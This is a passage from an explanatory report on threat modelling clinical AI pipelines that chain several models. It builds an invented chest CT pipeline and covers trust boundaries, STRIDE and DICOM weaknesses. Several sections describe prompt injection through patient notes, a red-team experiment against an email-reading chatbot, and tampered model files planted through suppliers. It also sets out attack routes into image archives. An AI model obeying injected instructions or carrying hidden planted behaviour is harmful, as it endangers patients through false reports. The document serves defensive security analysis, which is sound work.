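# Threat modelling for clinical AI systems that chain several models: trust boundaries, interfaces and security documentation

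## What is a multi-model clinical AI pipeline, and why model its threats as a whole?

A multi-model clinical AI pipeline is a set of machine-learning models, and the surrounding software, in which one model's output becomes another's input. For example, one model might select the usable images from a scan, another might look for anything suspicious in them, and a language model might write up the result for a doctor. The models often come from different companies. Threat modelling is a software security practice in which a team works out what an attacker could do to a system, what harm would follow and what to do about it. This is harder for a pipeline than for a single model, because the way the parts fit together can harm a patient even if each company has tested its own part thoroughly.

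### Why clinical products chain models

Regulation partly explains why clinical AI systems chain several models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical software for a stated use, which can be narrow. For example, it cleared Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI (FDA, 2026), which finds, outlines and measures nodules (small spots in the lung, most of them benign) on screening CT scans. The product's indications for use, published by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics on its page *Synapse Lung Nodule AI*, exclude a further diagnostic use. Another product, RevealAI-Lung, does roughly the complementary job. According to the device description that Innolitics publishes, the radiologist finds the nodule and the software returns a score to help judge its cancer risk. A hospital that wants software for both jobs can join two such products.

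A hospital can also buy one tool that both detects nodules and characterises them. eyonis LCS, which FDA (2026) cleared in February, does both, and it reports a malignancy score, diameters and a volume for each nodule, according to the indications that Innolitics reproduces. Chaining models is therefore a choice, but having results scattered across separate tools commonly pushes hospitals towards it. *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 AI algorithms have FDA clearance, most of them for medical imaging. It describes a radiologist who opens one chest CT and finds one tool's results in the image archive, another tool's risk score in a separate worklist, and a third tool behind its own login. Hospitals would rather have software bring these together than have staff do it.

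Cost is another reason to use several models. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a fixed core of clinical rules with language models in tiers around it. Cheap models sort the incoming material, mid-priced ones screen it, the most capable ones assess only the doubtful cases, and people review what remains. The design is a proposal, not a working hospital system, but the same cost argument would apply to anyone who processes every message and document in a clinic.

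### Three documented systems

The best-documented imaging example comes from the US National Institutes of Health, where Harmon, Tetreault and colleagues connected a chain of models to the hospital's image archive (*Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI*, 2025). A radiologist sends a prostate MRI to a server, where a selector sorts the images by matching text rules against their labels. One model outlines the prostate, and another uses the outline to crop the images and then marks suspected tumours. The marks go to another company's biopsy system, where the radiologist can accept, reject or redraw them.

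The chain ran successfully on 57 of the first 58 patients. The remaining scan lacked a required image type, so the selector failed and the pipeline halted without a result. Halting is a good way to handle a missing input, but this case doesn't show how the chain handles an input that is present but wrong. Errors matter because the last model's output helped decide where needles went in the next phase of the study. Of the 72 biopsy targets that radiologists accepted in that phase, 23 were spots that the AI had proposed and the radiologist had not marked at first.

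UpDoc, an insulin-management product that FDA cleared in December 2025, is structured differently. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a Conversation Service that talks with patients and a separate Clinical Service. A clinician sets the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment algorithm and the glucose targets, and the software computes instructions from those settings. Any later change to the product must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. The summary does not use the words "language model". The law firm McGuireWoods notes that the company describes UpDoc as a device with patient-facing language models.

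UpDoc slightly stretches the definition of a pipeline, since its dosing part is a set of rules rather than a trained model. But it still has the interface that matters for security, between the software that interprets speech and the rules that set the dose. A patient can report a blood glucose reading by voice, the software turns the words into a number, and the rules compute a dose from whatever number they receive.

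A newer arrangement passes data in a loop. The software company Jacobian announced on 30 November 2026 that its agent takes a draft report from ARIES, an image-reading model from another organisation, MedikaMind, and adapts it to the radiologist's habits. When the radiologist adds findings, the agent sends them back to ARIES, which re-examines the scan and updates the draft. Imaging Technology News' *Jacobian Announces Update to Agentic AI Platform* (2026) describes this as a research-focused collaboration, so it isn't evidence of routine use. However, because of such loops, a threat model can't assume that data only moves forward.

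### An invented chest CT pipeline

The following pipeline is invented and serves as the running example throughout. Each of its parts has real counterparts.

A patient has a chest CT, and the scan goes into the hospital's image archive. The scan is fetched by an orchestrator, the software that calls the models in order, carries data between them and holds the credentials to do so. One scan produces several sets of images, called series. Model A selects the right series and rejects poor ones. Model B finds and outlines lung nodules. Model C scores each nodule's cancer risk. Model D, a language model, drafts the report from these results and the patient's earlier notes. A radiologist reads the draft next to the images and signs or corrects it.

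The hospital runs the archive, the health record, the orchestrator and the viewer. One manufacturer makes A and B, which run on a server inside the hospital. A second manufacturer runs C in its own cloud. A third company hosts D.

| Interface | From and to | What crosses | Who controls each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image archive to orchestrator | The CT images and their labels | Hospital; hospital |
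| 2 | Orchestrator to A | Every series in the scan | Hospital; maker of A and B |
| 3 | A to B | The chosen series | Maker of A and B; same |
| 4 | B to C | Nodule outlines, measurements and matching image regions | Maker of A and B; maker of C |
| 5 | C to D | Risk scores, with B's measurements | Maker of C; host of D |
| 6 | Health record to D | Earlier notes as free text | Hospital; host of D |
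| 7 | D to the radiologist's viewer | The draft report | Host of D; hospital |
| 8 | Vendors and update servers to A, B, C and D | New software, model files and settings | Each supplier; whoever runs the model |

The table shows where data comes from and where it ends up. The orchestrator carries the data on interfaces 3, 4 and 5, so a measurement sent from B to C passes through hospital software and then over the internet.

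*State of the AI* describes an existing orchestrator of this kind, DEWEY, which sorts new scans by their labels, starts the matching AI jobs and sends the results back to the archive. Hospitals automate this step partly to avoid human error. A user who triggers an algorithm by hand may send it the wrong series, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Radiology Workflow* points out. Drafting models are in live use too. Between January and April 2025, radiologists at one group worked with AI-written CT reports offered as an optional template in their reporting software, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*.

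Two data standards recur in the table. DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, carries a scan's pixels along with labels that record whose scan it is and how the machine took it. It can also carry results that software computed from the images, such as outlines and structured reports. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health record data between systems, splits a record into pieces, such as a laboratory result, a prescription or a clinical note. Some pieces hold coded values that a receiving system can check against a list, and others hold free text.

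### The basic terms

*ISADM* (2025), a proposal for combining several threat-modelling schemes, notes that definitions of security terms like "asset", "threat" and "attack surface" vary with the setting and purpose of the analysis. This report uses these terms in their plain sense.

An *asset* is anything worth protecting. In the chest CT pipeline, the assets include the patient's images and notes, the correctness of the final report, and its arrival on time. A *threat* is something that could damage an asset, such as a person who alters a nodule's measurements in transit. An *interface* is any point where data, code or commands pass from one component to another. The *attack surface* is all the points where an attacker could put something into the system or take something out, so it extends beyond the eight interfaces to include the server room door and the administrator's password.

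A *trust boundary* is a conceptual line in the system where the receiver should check whatever crosses before accepting it. The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), written by the US non-profits MITRE and MDIC with FDA funding, describes trust boundaries as ideas and assumptions of the modelling team, so two competent teams may draw them differently. Interface 4 is an easy case because data there passes from one company's product to another's.

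A *threat model* is a structured account of what could be attacked, how, with what result, and what is done about it. The playbook organises the work around four questions from the security specialist Adam Shostack: what system the team is working on, how it could fail, how the team will respond to each problem, and whether the analysis was good enough. The first question is harder to answer for a chain of models, because the maker of C is working on a risk score and only the hospital is working on the whole pipeline.

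### How a chain fails when every model works

Suppose model B finds a nodule and correctly measures it at 14 millimetres. Someone who can alter messages on interface 4 changes the figure to 4 millimetres. Model C uses the diameter in its calculation and returns a low risk score, which is correct for a nodule of that size. Model D then drafts a report that describes a small, low-risk nodule. Models A, B, C and D have all behaved as specified, but the report is wrong in a way that could delay a cancer diagnosis.

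A simple check on the value would not catch the error, because four millimetres is an ordinary size for a nodule. eyonis LCS, the real product mentioned above, covers nodules from 4 to 30 millimetres. C could have found the conflict by recomputing the diameter from the outline that came with it, but nobody had asked its manufacturer to build that in. The last defence is the radiologist, who still has the CT on the screen and may see that the nodule is bigger than the size given in the draft.

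The clinical part of the story is realistic. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score to determine malignancy risk* concerns software that feeds nodule features into the Brock model, an established formula for cancer risk. The paper's introduction explains that such estimates combine clinical and imaging characteristics and determine how doctors manage the patient. A false feature can therefore lead directly to a wrong decision.

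This type of failure can happen without an attacker. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* gives the example of a fully authorised request for patient data that supplies a model with a measurement whose definition has changed since the model's developers last checked it, or that sends data to a model approved for a different population. Access controls and logs would not show a problem.

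Outside medicine, *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), a study of several detectors working in sequence, likewise argues that isolated evaluations fail to capture the robustness of the whole system. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes at length, similarly treats "the final user-facing device, as configured" as the thing to evaluate, rather than the underlying model alone. The discussion paper is a request for comments and sets no policy. Its principle also fits a single product better than the chest CT pipeline, where three companies and a hospital each hold a part and none of them sells the final device.

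### Compound threat modelling

The remedy is to analyse the whole pipeline, including attacks that need weaknesses in more than one component. *Compound threat modelling* is a convenient description of this work, but as of December 2026 no published method appears to have that name. A similar phrase has an unrelated meaning in research on power grids. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) uses "compound" for a cyberattack timed to coincide with extreme weather.

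The closest published method comes from Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* They criticise most security research on language models for studying threats in isolation, and they model a healthcare assistant in which ordinary network attacks, attacks on trained models and manipulative text can all be steps on one attack path. For example, a stolen password might make a manipulated prompt possible. Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018), in *Threat Modeling for Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems*, had already addressed threat modelling for systems whose parts different parties operate and manage independently, which fairly describes the chest CT pipeline.

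A serious practical objection to modelling the whole pipeline is that the number of cases quickly becomes very large. If each of the eight interfaces is either sound or compromised, there are 255 combinations with at least one compromised, without counting the different things an attacker could do at each interface. The malware study covers only four cases because a full enumeration grows exponentially. Nagaraja and Bahsi instead start with three harms (interference with medical procedures, leaks of health records, and loss of access) and work backwards to the paths that lead to them. In their case study, many threats converged on a small number of dominant paths and shared choke points. They modelled only one system, with estimated scores and no live attacks, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to a chain of imaging models. If it does apply, analysing the whole pipeline is feasible.

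### Whom to defend against

The analysis has to consider at least four kinds of attacker, because each can reach a different part of the pipeline.

An outsider may have got onto the hospital network through a stolen password or an infected workstation. They can try to attack the interfaces inside the building, chiefly 1, 2 and 3, and the points where traffic for C and D leaves it. They need to know very little about machine learning to change a number.

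Insiders, such as hospital staff or a vendor's support engineer with a remote login, already have legitimate access. The orchestrator is their most valuable target because it holds credentials for every model in the chain.

A compromised supplier acts through interface 8, and may be as much a victim as the hospital. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) highlights this route, in which an attacker plants a tampered model file in a public repository and can thereby put hidden behaviour into a clinical system without touching hospital infrastructure. The hospital's network monitoring is unlikely to detect this. Model C has a related problem. Its manufacturer's cloud handles patient data during every scan, so a break-in there affects live results as well as future updates.

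The last attacker can only add text or images to a record. It might be a patient, or a clinic that sends a referral letter or an outside scan. A conventional analysis can easily leave out this attacker, who has no password and doesn't break into anything. Their material enters through interfaces 1 and 6, and text that a language model reads can redirect the model. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a clinical research system with several AI agents, notes that an instruction hidden in such text can also spread from agent to agent. D is the last model in the chest CT pipeline, but an instruction could still spread from it through the signed report, which goes into the health record and comes back through interface 6 as an earlier note at the patient's next scan.

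## Where do the trust boundaries lie between chained models?

In the chest CT pipeline, all eight interfaces are trust boundaries, though for different reasons. Several more boundaries would not appear on a diagram of the hospital's network. A team can find the boundaries in six steps: list the assets, draw the data flow diagram, label each flow as data, code or commands, mark the boundaries, write down the assumption behind each one, and look for threats at every crossing. Later steps usually expose mistakes in earlier ones, so most teams will go through them more than once.

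### Listing the assets and drawing the diagram

Microsoft advises teams on its security blog to start with what they want to protect rather than with attacks, and warns that they often under-protect abstract assets such as correctness. For the CT pipeline, the correctness of the final report matters most to the patient, but it does not reside in any single machine. The team can split it into pieces that are each produced by one component: the right patient's images, the nodule's outline, its diameter, the risk score and the wording of the draft. The other components only carry or use each piece.

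Model files and training data belong on the list too. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) notes that an adversary can change a model's decisions without attacking the running model. The adversary can instead target the training data, the training process or the way developers validate the model.

No one person knows all of this. *SecMLOps* (2026) describes an analysis of a pedestrian-detection system in which a security engineer led the sessions, a solution architect mapped the data flows, and a data scientist identified the weaknesses specific to machine learning. For the CT pipeline, those people would work for four organisations, and only the hospital has an obvious reason to bring them together.

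A data flow diagram shows components, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. The playbook by MITRE and MDIC uses a notation called DFD3, which has five symbols. A sharp-cornered rectangle is an external entity (anything outside the team's control), a rounded rectangle is a process (any running code), a drum is a data store, an arrow is a data flow, and a dashed closed shape is a trust boundary. The playbook advises against drawing boundaries as single lines or arcs, because readers then can't tell what is inside them.

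One of the playbook's worked examples is close to the CT pipeline. It is an invented hospital scanner that sends images to an archive and results to a health record. The first sketch shows only the main hardware: a scanning ring, the base that holds it and a control station. The second adds ports, storage and operating systems, as well as a boundary between the base and the control station, because someone could easily unplug the cable that joins them. It still has no boundary between the ring and the base, a shortcut that the playbook says the team may need to revisit.

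For the most important flows, the playbook then uses swim lane diagrams, which give each participant a lane and show the messages between them in order. It includes deliberately flawed diagrams as an exercise. In one, the control station checks the validity of the scan results, but the diagram doesn't explain how. The check might be a CRC32 checksum, a short number computed from the data to detect accidental damage. It would detect errors caused by a noisy cable, but not changes made by someone who also recomputes the checksum. A diagram that uses words such as "validate" or "encrypt" therefore needs to name the mechanism and its version.

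### Data, code or commands

In its February 2026 cybersecurity guidance, FDA suggests that manufacturers state whether each communication path carries data, code or commands. Most paths in the CT pipeline look easy to label. Interfaces 1 to 5 carry data and a command to process it, and interface 8 carries code and settings.

Two flows are harder to label. A model file may contain only numbers, so an IT department could reasonably call it data, but replacing it changes what the product does. The earlier notes that reach D through interface 6 are data to the doctor who wrote them, but D may treat a sentence in them as a command. Microsoft recommends explicitly separating instructions from data in such systems, which is difficult when a language model receives both as text. A cautious rule is to label each flow by the most powerful effect it could have on the receiver, whatever the sender intended.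 Under this rule, the model file counts as code and the notes count as possible commands.

FDA also wants the diagram to show indirect paths, including those that run through an intermediary. Interfaces 3, 4 and 5 run through the orchestrator, so each becomes two arrows. Interface 8 becomes four, one for each model. The eight interfaces become fourteen crossings.

### Six tests for a boundary

The playbook offers some rules of thumb. A boundary probably belongs wherever a control such as a firewall or a login already exists, and wherever data or code passes to or from an outside party's device. A team could also draw a boundary between every pair of components, which the playbook calls valid but perhaps not scalable. These rules cover most of an ordinary software system. Chained models need a few more questions, because a message can pass every login and still be unsafe to use. Six tests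 cover both:

1. **Does control pass to another organisation?** If so, neither side can inspect the other's software or order a repair.
2. **Do privileges change?** The risky direction is towards a receiver that can do things the sender can't, since a crafted message might borrow its powers.
3. **Does the origin of the data become unverifiable?** The receiver may know who delivered a message but not who produced it.
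4. **Can text be read as instructions?** This applies wherever a language model is the reader.
5. **Do data of several patients mix?** Where they share a store or a service, only an identifier keeps them apart.
6. **Does the receiving model leave the conditions it was validated for?** Its measured accuracy may not hold there.

The table applies the tests to the CT pipeline, assuming that A and B process one scan at a time and clear their memory between scans.

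| Interface | Another organisation? | Receiver has extra privileges? | Origin unverifiable? | Text as instructions? | Patients mixed? | Outside validated conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Archive to orchestrator | No | Yes: credentials for every model | Yes, for scans from other clinics | No, unless image labels later reach D | Yes: the archive holds every patient | No model receives |
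| 2. Orchestrator to A | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes, with an untested scanner or setting |
| 3. A to B | No, but hospital software carries the data | No | Yes, unless A signs its output | No | No | Yes, if A picks an unsuitable series |
| 4. B to C | Yes | Yes: C's servers hold other hospitals' data | Yes, unless B signs | No | Yes: shared cloud | Yes, if C's maker tested only on radiologists' outlines |
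| 5. C to D | Yes | Yes: D also receives the patient's notes | Yes, unless C signs | Yes, in any text field | Yes: shared service | Yes, if D's host tested with other kinds of score |
| 6. Health record to D | Yes | Yes: D drafts the report | Yes: letters and pasted text | Yes | Yes: misfiled notes | Yes, with unfamiliar styles or languages |
| 7. D to viewer | Yes | Yes: the draft can become a signed record | Yes: several sources merge into one text | No: a person reads it | Yes: the viewer must match draft to patient | No model receives |
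| 8. Vendors and update servers to A, B, C and D | Yes | Yes: the update runs as code | Yes, for borrowed model files and training data | Yes, in D's standing instructions | No, but one update affects every patient | Yes: nobody has tested the new version in this chain |

The yeses in a row show which checks the receiver needs, but their number doesn't measure the danger. For example, an unverifiable origin calls for a signature from whoever produced the data, and data that mixes patients calls for a comparison of identifiers on both sides.

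The test about validated conditions applies even without an attacker. RevealAI-Lung, the real scoring product described earlier, relies on a radiologist to find the nodule. If a hospital connected a similar product to an automatic detector, the scoring model would receive outlines from a source its maker may never have tested. An attacker could also exploit such a gap by steering inputs towards untested conditions.

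### Boundaries that a network diagram misses

Models A and B run on one server, so a network diagram shows them as one box with one line to the orchestrator. That line carries interfaces 2 and 3 and the first half of interface 4. The boundary between A and B is still worth drawing because, if both run under the same user account, a flaw in the code A uses to open image files could also give an attacker control of B.

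MITRE and MDIC draw boundaries inside a single device for a similar reason. In their fictional ankle monitor, they separate the Bluetooth connection and other external interfaces from the core operating system, which leads the team to ask how the device would keep working if the Bluetooth software crashed. The equivalent questions for A and B are whether one can write to the other's files and whether one can use up the memory the other needs.

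Drawing one trust boundary around A and B because they have the same maker can leave threats between them out of the analysis. In its healthcare case study, *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) treats a flow that stays inside one boundary as trusted and leaves it out of the search for threats. Under that rule, a single boundary around A and B would exclude anything that passes directly between them on the server, such as shared files and memory. It would also exclude Interface 3 if the diagram showed it as one arrow from A to B instead of showing its detour through the orchestrator, which lies outside the boundary.

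It can be reasonable not to draw a trust boundary across a data flow if something else protects it. Jaal and Bahsi put model training and model tuning inside one boundary because they assume the organisation's procedures protect what passes between them. They put data preparation inside a separate boundary because a different team may handle it and the labelled data is an attractive target. A boundary can therefore run between two teams in the same company.

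A less visible boundary lies inside D's input. D's standing instructions, the risk score, the measurements and the earlier notes can arrive in a single request as continuous text, so the boundary falls within a message, where no firewall can enforce it.

Physical access also creates crossings that people leave off the diagram. According to the playbook, a boundary with no documented path across it probably has an undocumented one. In the CT pipeline, that path could be a support engineer's laptop or a disc of old scans that a patient brings in.

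Training data is a more disputed case. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* tells teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both their training data and its provider, and presents this as a change in how to view trust boundaries. Adam Shostack, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, found that puzzling. He saw it as a reminder to track all the boundaries, not a reason to view them differently.

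Shostack seems right about the concept, since data from an outside supplier crosses an ordinary trust boundary. Microsoft's advice is still useful in practice, because it's easy to leave out a crossing that happened two years ago at another company. On the CT diagram, the training data for all four models belongs at the far end of interface 8, even though the hospital can't inspect it.

### The assumption behind each boundary

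The team should write down the assumption behind each boundary. In its guidance, FDA asks manufacturers for evidence of their boundary analysis and the reasons for their boundary assumptions. For interface 4, an assumption might read, "The orchestrator forwards B's measurements to C unchanged, complete and for the right patient." That is specific enough to test, unlike "The connection is secure."

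FDA says that a threat model should state its assumptions about the environment, and gives the example that hospital networks are inherently hostile. It recommends that manufacturers assume an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop and replay packets, the small units in which a network carries data. This assumption keeps manufacturers from counting a hospital's firewall among their product's protections when they can't know how well the hospital maintains it.

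At interface 4, an adversary who can alter packets can change a measurement from 14 millimetres to 4. One who can only drop packets might remove the second of two nodules, and C would not detect the loss unless the message also included the number of nodules to expect. An adversary who can replay packets can record a genuine message and send it again later, so that C scores last year's smaller nodule instead of this year's. Encryption alone doesn't prevent a replay, because the adversary can resend the message without reading it. FDA recommends measures such as a nonce, a number that the sender uses only once, so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. Including the examination's identifier in the protected part of the message would also help.

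The hostile-network assumption covers the connections between machines but not the machines themselves. The orchestrator receives B's measurement over one encrypted connection and sends it to C over another. It holds the measurement in readable form in between, so an attacker inside the orchestrator could change the figure while both connections work correctly. In its guidance, FDA partly addresses this by asking how the design protects data during each handoff from one path to the next. However, the guidance is non-binding and is addressed to manufacturers that apply to FDA, which a hospital that writes its own orchestrator may never do.

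### Authentic messages and correct ones

B could use a digital signature to protect its measurement from changes by the orchestrator. B computes a code from the message using a secret key, and C checks the code using the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the message since B signed it. A valid signature at interface 4 proves that the measurement came from B or someone else who holds B's key, but not that B measured the nodule correctly.

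An appendix to FDA's guidance makes this distinction, noting that cryptographic authentication verifies the integrity of data and not its validity. Elsewhere, the same appendix says less precisely that authenticity "implies that data is accurate", and a hurried reader might conclude that a signature is enough to establish accuracy.

Suppose a nodule is 14 millimetres across, with a dense core and a hazy rim. B outlines only the core, reports a diameter of 6 millimetres, and signs the result. C confirms that the signature is valid, then checks that the message is well formed and that the diameter is within a safe range, as FDA also recommends. The message passes because 6 millimetres is an ordinary size. Recomputing the diameter from the outline would have exposed the altered figure in the earlier example, but it doesn't help here because the outline contains the same mistake.

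Only a comparison with the image could reveal the error. C receives the matching image regions, so its maker could build a second, independent measurement. That would be expensive, and the maker would then have to decide which figure to use when the two disagree. Leaving the check to the radiologist may be reasonable, provided that someone decides this deliberately and tells the hospital. The MITRE and MDIC playbook highlights the silent acceptance and transfer of risk as a frequent problem in threat modelling, and it could easily happen here.

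An attacker can cause the same problem by altering the scan before it reaches B. B then measures the altered image and signs the result. The signature is genuine, so it makes the false measurement look more trustworthy.

### How trust becomes transitive

Trust becomes transitive when one component accepts something because an earlier component accepted it. In the CT pipeline, B treats a series as fit for use because A passed it. C treats a region as a nodule in the named patient because B outlined it. D puts C's score into a sentence. Each step looks reasonable if one considers only the two components involved.

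"Accepted" means something different at each step. A checks whether the images are sharp and of the right type, and B looks for nodules. The orchestrator took the patient's name from the archive, which may have taken it from another clinic's disc. By the time the score reaches D, the scan has been through three models, which looks like good evidence that it is sound, but none of them checked whether it belongs to the named patient.

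C's maker has no contract with the maker of A and B, may not know that A exists, and might not hear if the hospital replaced A. Yet C's scores depend on which series A selects. The orchestrator further hides this dependence by calling C with its own credentials, so C's log shows a valid request from the hospital regardless of which software produced the measurement.

One remedy is to send evidence with each result. B's message could include the version of A that selected the series, the checks that A ran, and the scan's source, and mark anything that nobody has verified. C could then reject a measurement from an untested version. The three suppliers and the hospital would have to agree on a format, and C's maker would have to decide what to do with the rejected scans. Rejecting every outside scan would avoid this problem, but the chain would then be of little use to patients who have just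 moved from another city.

### Applying STRIDE to every crossing

The last step uses STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types that Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft. Each type is the violation of a property that a secure system should have, as *TRACE* (2026), a survey and proposal on threat-modelling methods, sets out. At interface 4 the checklist produces questions like these:

| Threat type | Property at risk | Question at interface 4 |
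|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Could another program pose as B, or as C when the score comes back? |
| Tampering | Integrity | Could someone change the diameter on the way? |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (proof of who did what) | After a missed cancer, could B's maker deny having supplied that figure? |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Could someone read the image regions on their way to the cloud? |
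| Denial of service | Availability | Could someone stop the score from arriving, and would the report go out without it? |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Could a malformed outline give its sender control of C's servers? |

The playbook recommends asking such questions as if existing protections were absent, because protections fail. It also advises teams not to argue for long about categories. A stolen password might count as spoofing or as elevation of privilege, and either is fine as long as the threat is listed.

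With fourteen crossings and six threat types, the CT pipeline gives 84 questions. Many have quick answers, so this is perhaps a few days' work. *TRACE* lists the rapid growth in the number of threats among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with its dependence on a good diagram and its lack of built-in ranking. Teams with very large systems can concentrate on the flows that cross boundaries, and teams with smaller systems can also go through every element on the diagram.

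When a team looks for threats element by element, the symbol it chooses for each element determines which threats it considers. In the standard version, the team considers all six threat types for a process. For a data flow, it considers only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and for a data store, the same three and sometimes repudiation. For an external entity, it considers only spoofing and repudiation, because the team usually doesn't know how the outside party built its system.

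The hospital will naturally draw C as an external entity, while C's maker draws it as a process. The hospital's checklist then has no question about tampering with C, although a tampered C would harm the hospital's patients. Teams can override the standard checklist because the playbook describes it as an aid, not a hard rule. In its pedestrian-detection analysis, *SecMLOps* lists tampering as a threat to the external sources of images and models.

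### Putting trained models on the diagram

Jaal and Bahsi looked at how earlier studies drew machine-learning components and found no common practice. Some drew the model as an external entity, which hides the threats of tampering and information disclosure. Their own case was a healthcare system that collects blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen readings from patients' sensors and uses a model to support medical decisions.

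The diagram has two external entities, ten processes, two data stores and twenty-five data flows. Four of the processes, one of the stores and nine of the flows belong to the machine-learning part. The four processes are data preparation, training, tuning and performance monitoring. The store is the model registry, which holds model files with their versions and settings. The flows include the labelled training data, the trained model, each query to the model and each prediction. Three of the six trust boundaries surround machine-learning parts, one each for data preparation, model development and model operation.

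Of the 18 threats identified for the machine-learning parts, ten were conventional, such as eavesdropping, and eight were adversarial, meaning that they target the model or its training data. A single diagram is useful because it shows how the two kinds combine. For example, tampering with the query from the hospital system to the model can amount to evasion, where a small change to the input produces a wrong prediction. Reading the query is an ordinary privacy breach, but an attacker who collects enough queries and predictions can build a copy of the model and use it to prepare the evasion.

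Four experts reviewed the work and broadly agreed with it, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since they were recruited through the authors' professional networks. One expert suggested separating the deployed model from the store of older versions.

For a chain of models, a team should probably go further than that and draw the model file as a data store and the running model as a process. In Jaal and Bahsi's diagram, the registry answers queries with predictions, so one data store symbol represents both. Teams don't ask about spoofing for a data store, but an impostor could spoof model C by answering in its place and returning low scores. Drawing the running model as a separate process brings back the missing questions, including the one about spoofing.

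The case study also assumes that one organisation builds and runs everything. Jaal and Bahsi say that bought-in models and cloud services may face different threats and should be studied separately. The CT pipeline consists almost entirely of such components, so their diagram is a useful guide to symbols but not to where to draw the pipeline's trust boundaries.

### What STRIDE misses about trained models

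STRIDE is used to find broken security properties, but a trained model can give a harmful answer even when none is broken. The 6-millimetre measurement was authentic, unaltered, private, on time and sent by software with permission to send it. Tampering is the closest category, but nobody had tampered with anything. According to *TRACE*, STRIDE's categories also don't cover who is acting or whether anyone authorised the action. This matters when an orchestrator makes every request under its own name.

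*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), one of several attempts to adapt the checklist, gives each category a new meaning for AI systems. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, information disclosure becomes the recovery of training data through repeated queries, and elevation of privilege becomes a bypass of the model's safety training. These meanings are useful prompts for D but less useful for A, B and C, because the mapping has no row for evasion, although the framework recommends a tool to test for it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the framework mainly targets language models.

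Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also tell teams to mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the diagram, without defining the term. It presumably means a crossing where nobody can predict with certainty how the model will respond to an input. Their one experiment gives some idea of such a crossing. They attacked a test chatbot that read customers' emails, using 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. They then strengthened the boundary between instructions and data by stripping the markup from retrieved documents and enclosing the documents in labels that marked them as outside material. The success rate fell to 15%. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

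A practical response is to keep the six categories and, wherever a trained model receives data, also ask what it will return for an input that is authentic, well formed and permitted, but unlike anything its maker tested. C may well return an ordinary-looking risk score with no warning. In that case, either C's maker or the hospital needs to put a check in front of it.

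## What can an attacker do where images, signals and records enter the pipeline?

In the chest CT pipeline, the scan reaches the models as files that cross interfaces 1 and 2. Anyone who can change a file on that route, or insert another, can change the result without altering a model.

### Getting an image into the archive

Two systems begin a DICOM image exchange with a handshake in which the caller gives its own AE title, a label of up to 16 characters, and the AE title of the system it wants to reach. The caller can then usually search the archive, retrieve images or store new ones. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the DICOM standard supports real logins and encryption but requires neither. An AE title is a poor substitute for a login because it is sent as readable text and anyone can copy it.

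In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues scanned the internet for DICOM servers. Removing decoys and other false signals cut the apparent total by 39%, leaving 3,979 servers that accepted connections and a test command without a login. Of these, 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. In October 2025, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues had also tested access to patient records, as reported in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026), by requesting a single record from each server and checking only the returned status code. The request succeeded on 1,780 DICOM services, but neither team tried to store an image.

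Most of these servers probably aren't hospital archives. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several more to clinics. Their laboratory test is more relevant to the CT pipeline, whose archive presumably sits behind a firewall. They installed six DICOM products from five vendors, and none enforced a login. In the default installations, any client that completed the handshake could run every operation, including storing files. The archive may therefore accept whatever an intruder sends once they have reached the hospital network.

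Read access to the archive also helps an attacker forge scans, because a real scan supplies the identifiers and scanner details that a convincing fake needs. It is unclear how much data the open servers hold. For the same earlier scan of the internet, Yaben and colleagues report over 16 million personal records, while *DICOMHawk* (2026) reports 43.5 million patient records.

There is little evidence about what attackers do with this access. Yaben and colleagues ran two decoy servers for 324 days and recorded 15 bulk searches for patient records, 12 of them from one academic institution's address, and no downloads. Their counts don't cover attempts to store images.

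Certificate authentication guards against false senders by ensuring that the archive accepts images only from known scanners and the orchestrator accepts them only from the archive. Checking AE titles keeps casual visitors out, and it accounted for most of the refusals that Brüggemann and colleagues encountered. But 170 machines disclosed their AE titles through an unprotected directory service.

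Brüggemann and colleagues point out that an expired certificate can cut off communication between medical devices, and they suggest that encryption inside a hospital may not be worth that risk. This concern is reasonable for a device that keeps a patient alive, but weaker for the CT pipeline, because a radiologist can read the scan without the models while someone renews the certificate.

Authentication also fails when the attacker controls a machine that has a valid certificate, such as an infected workstation. It cannot show that a scan made at another clinic is genuine.

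### What each part of a DICOM file exposes

A CT scan consists of many DICOM files, usually one per slice. Different software relies on different parts of each file, so the effect of false content depends on where it is.

| Part of the file | What relies on it | What false content could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble (the first 128 bytes) | Almost nothing in normal use | Let the file double as a program |
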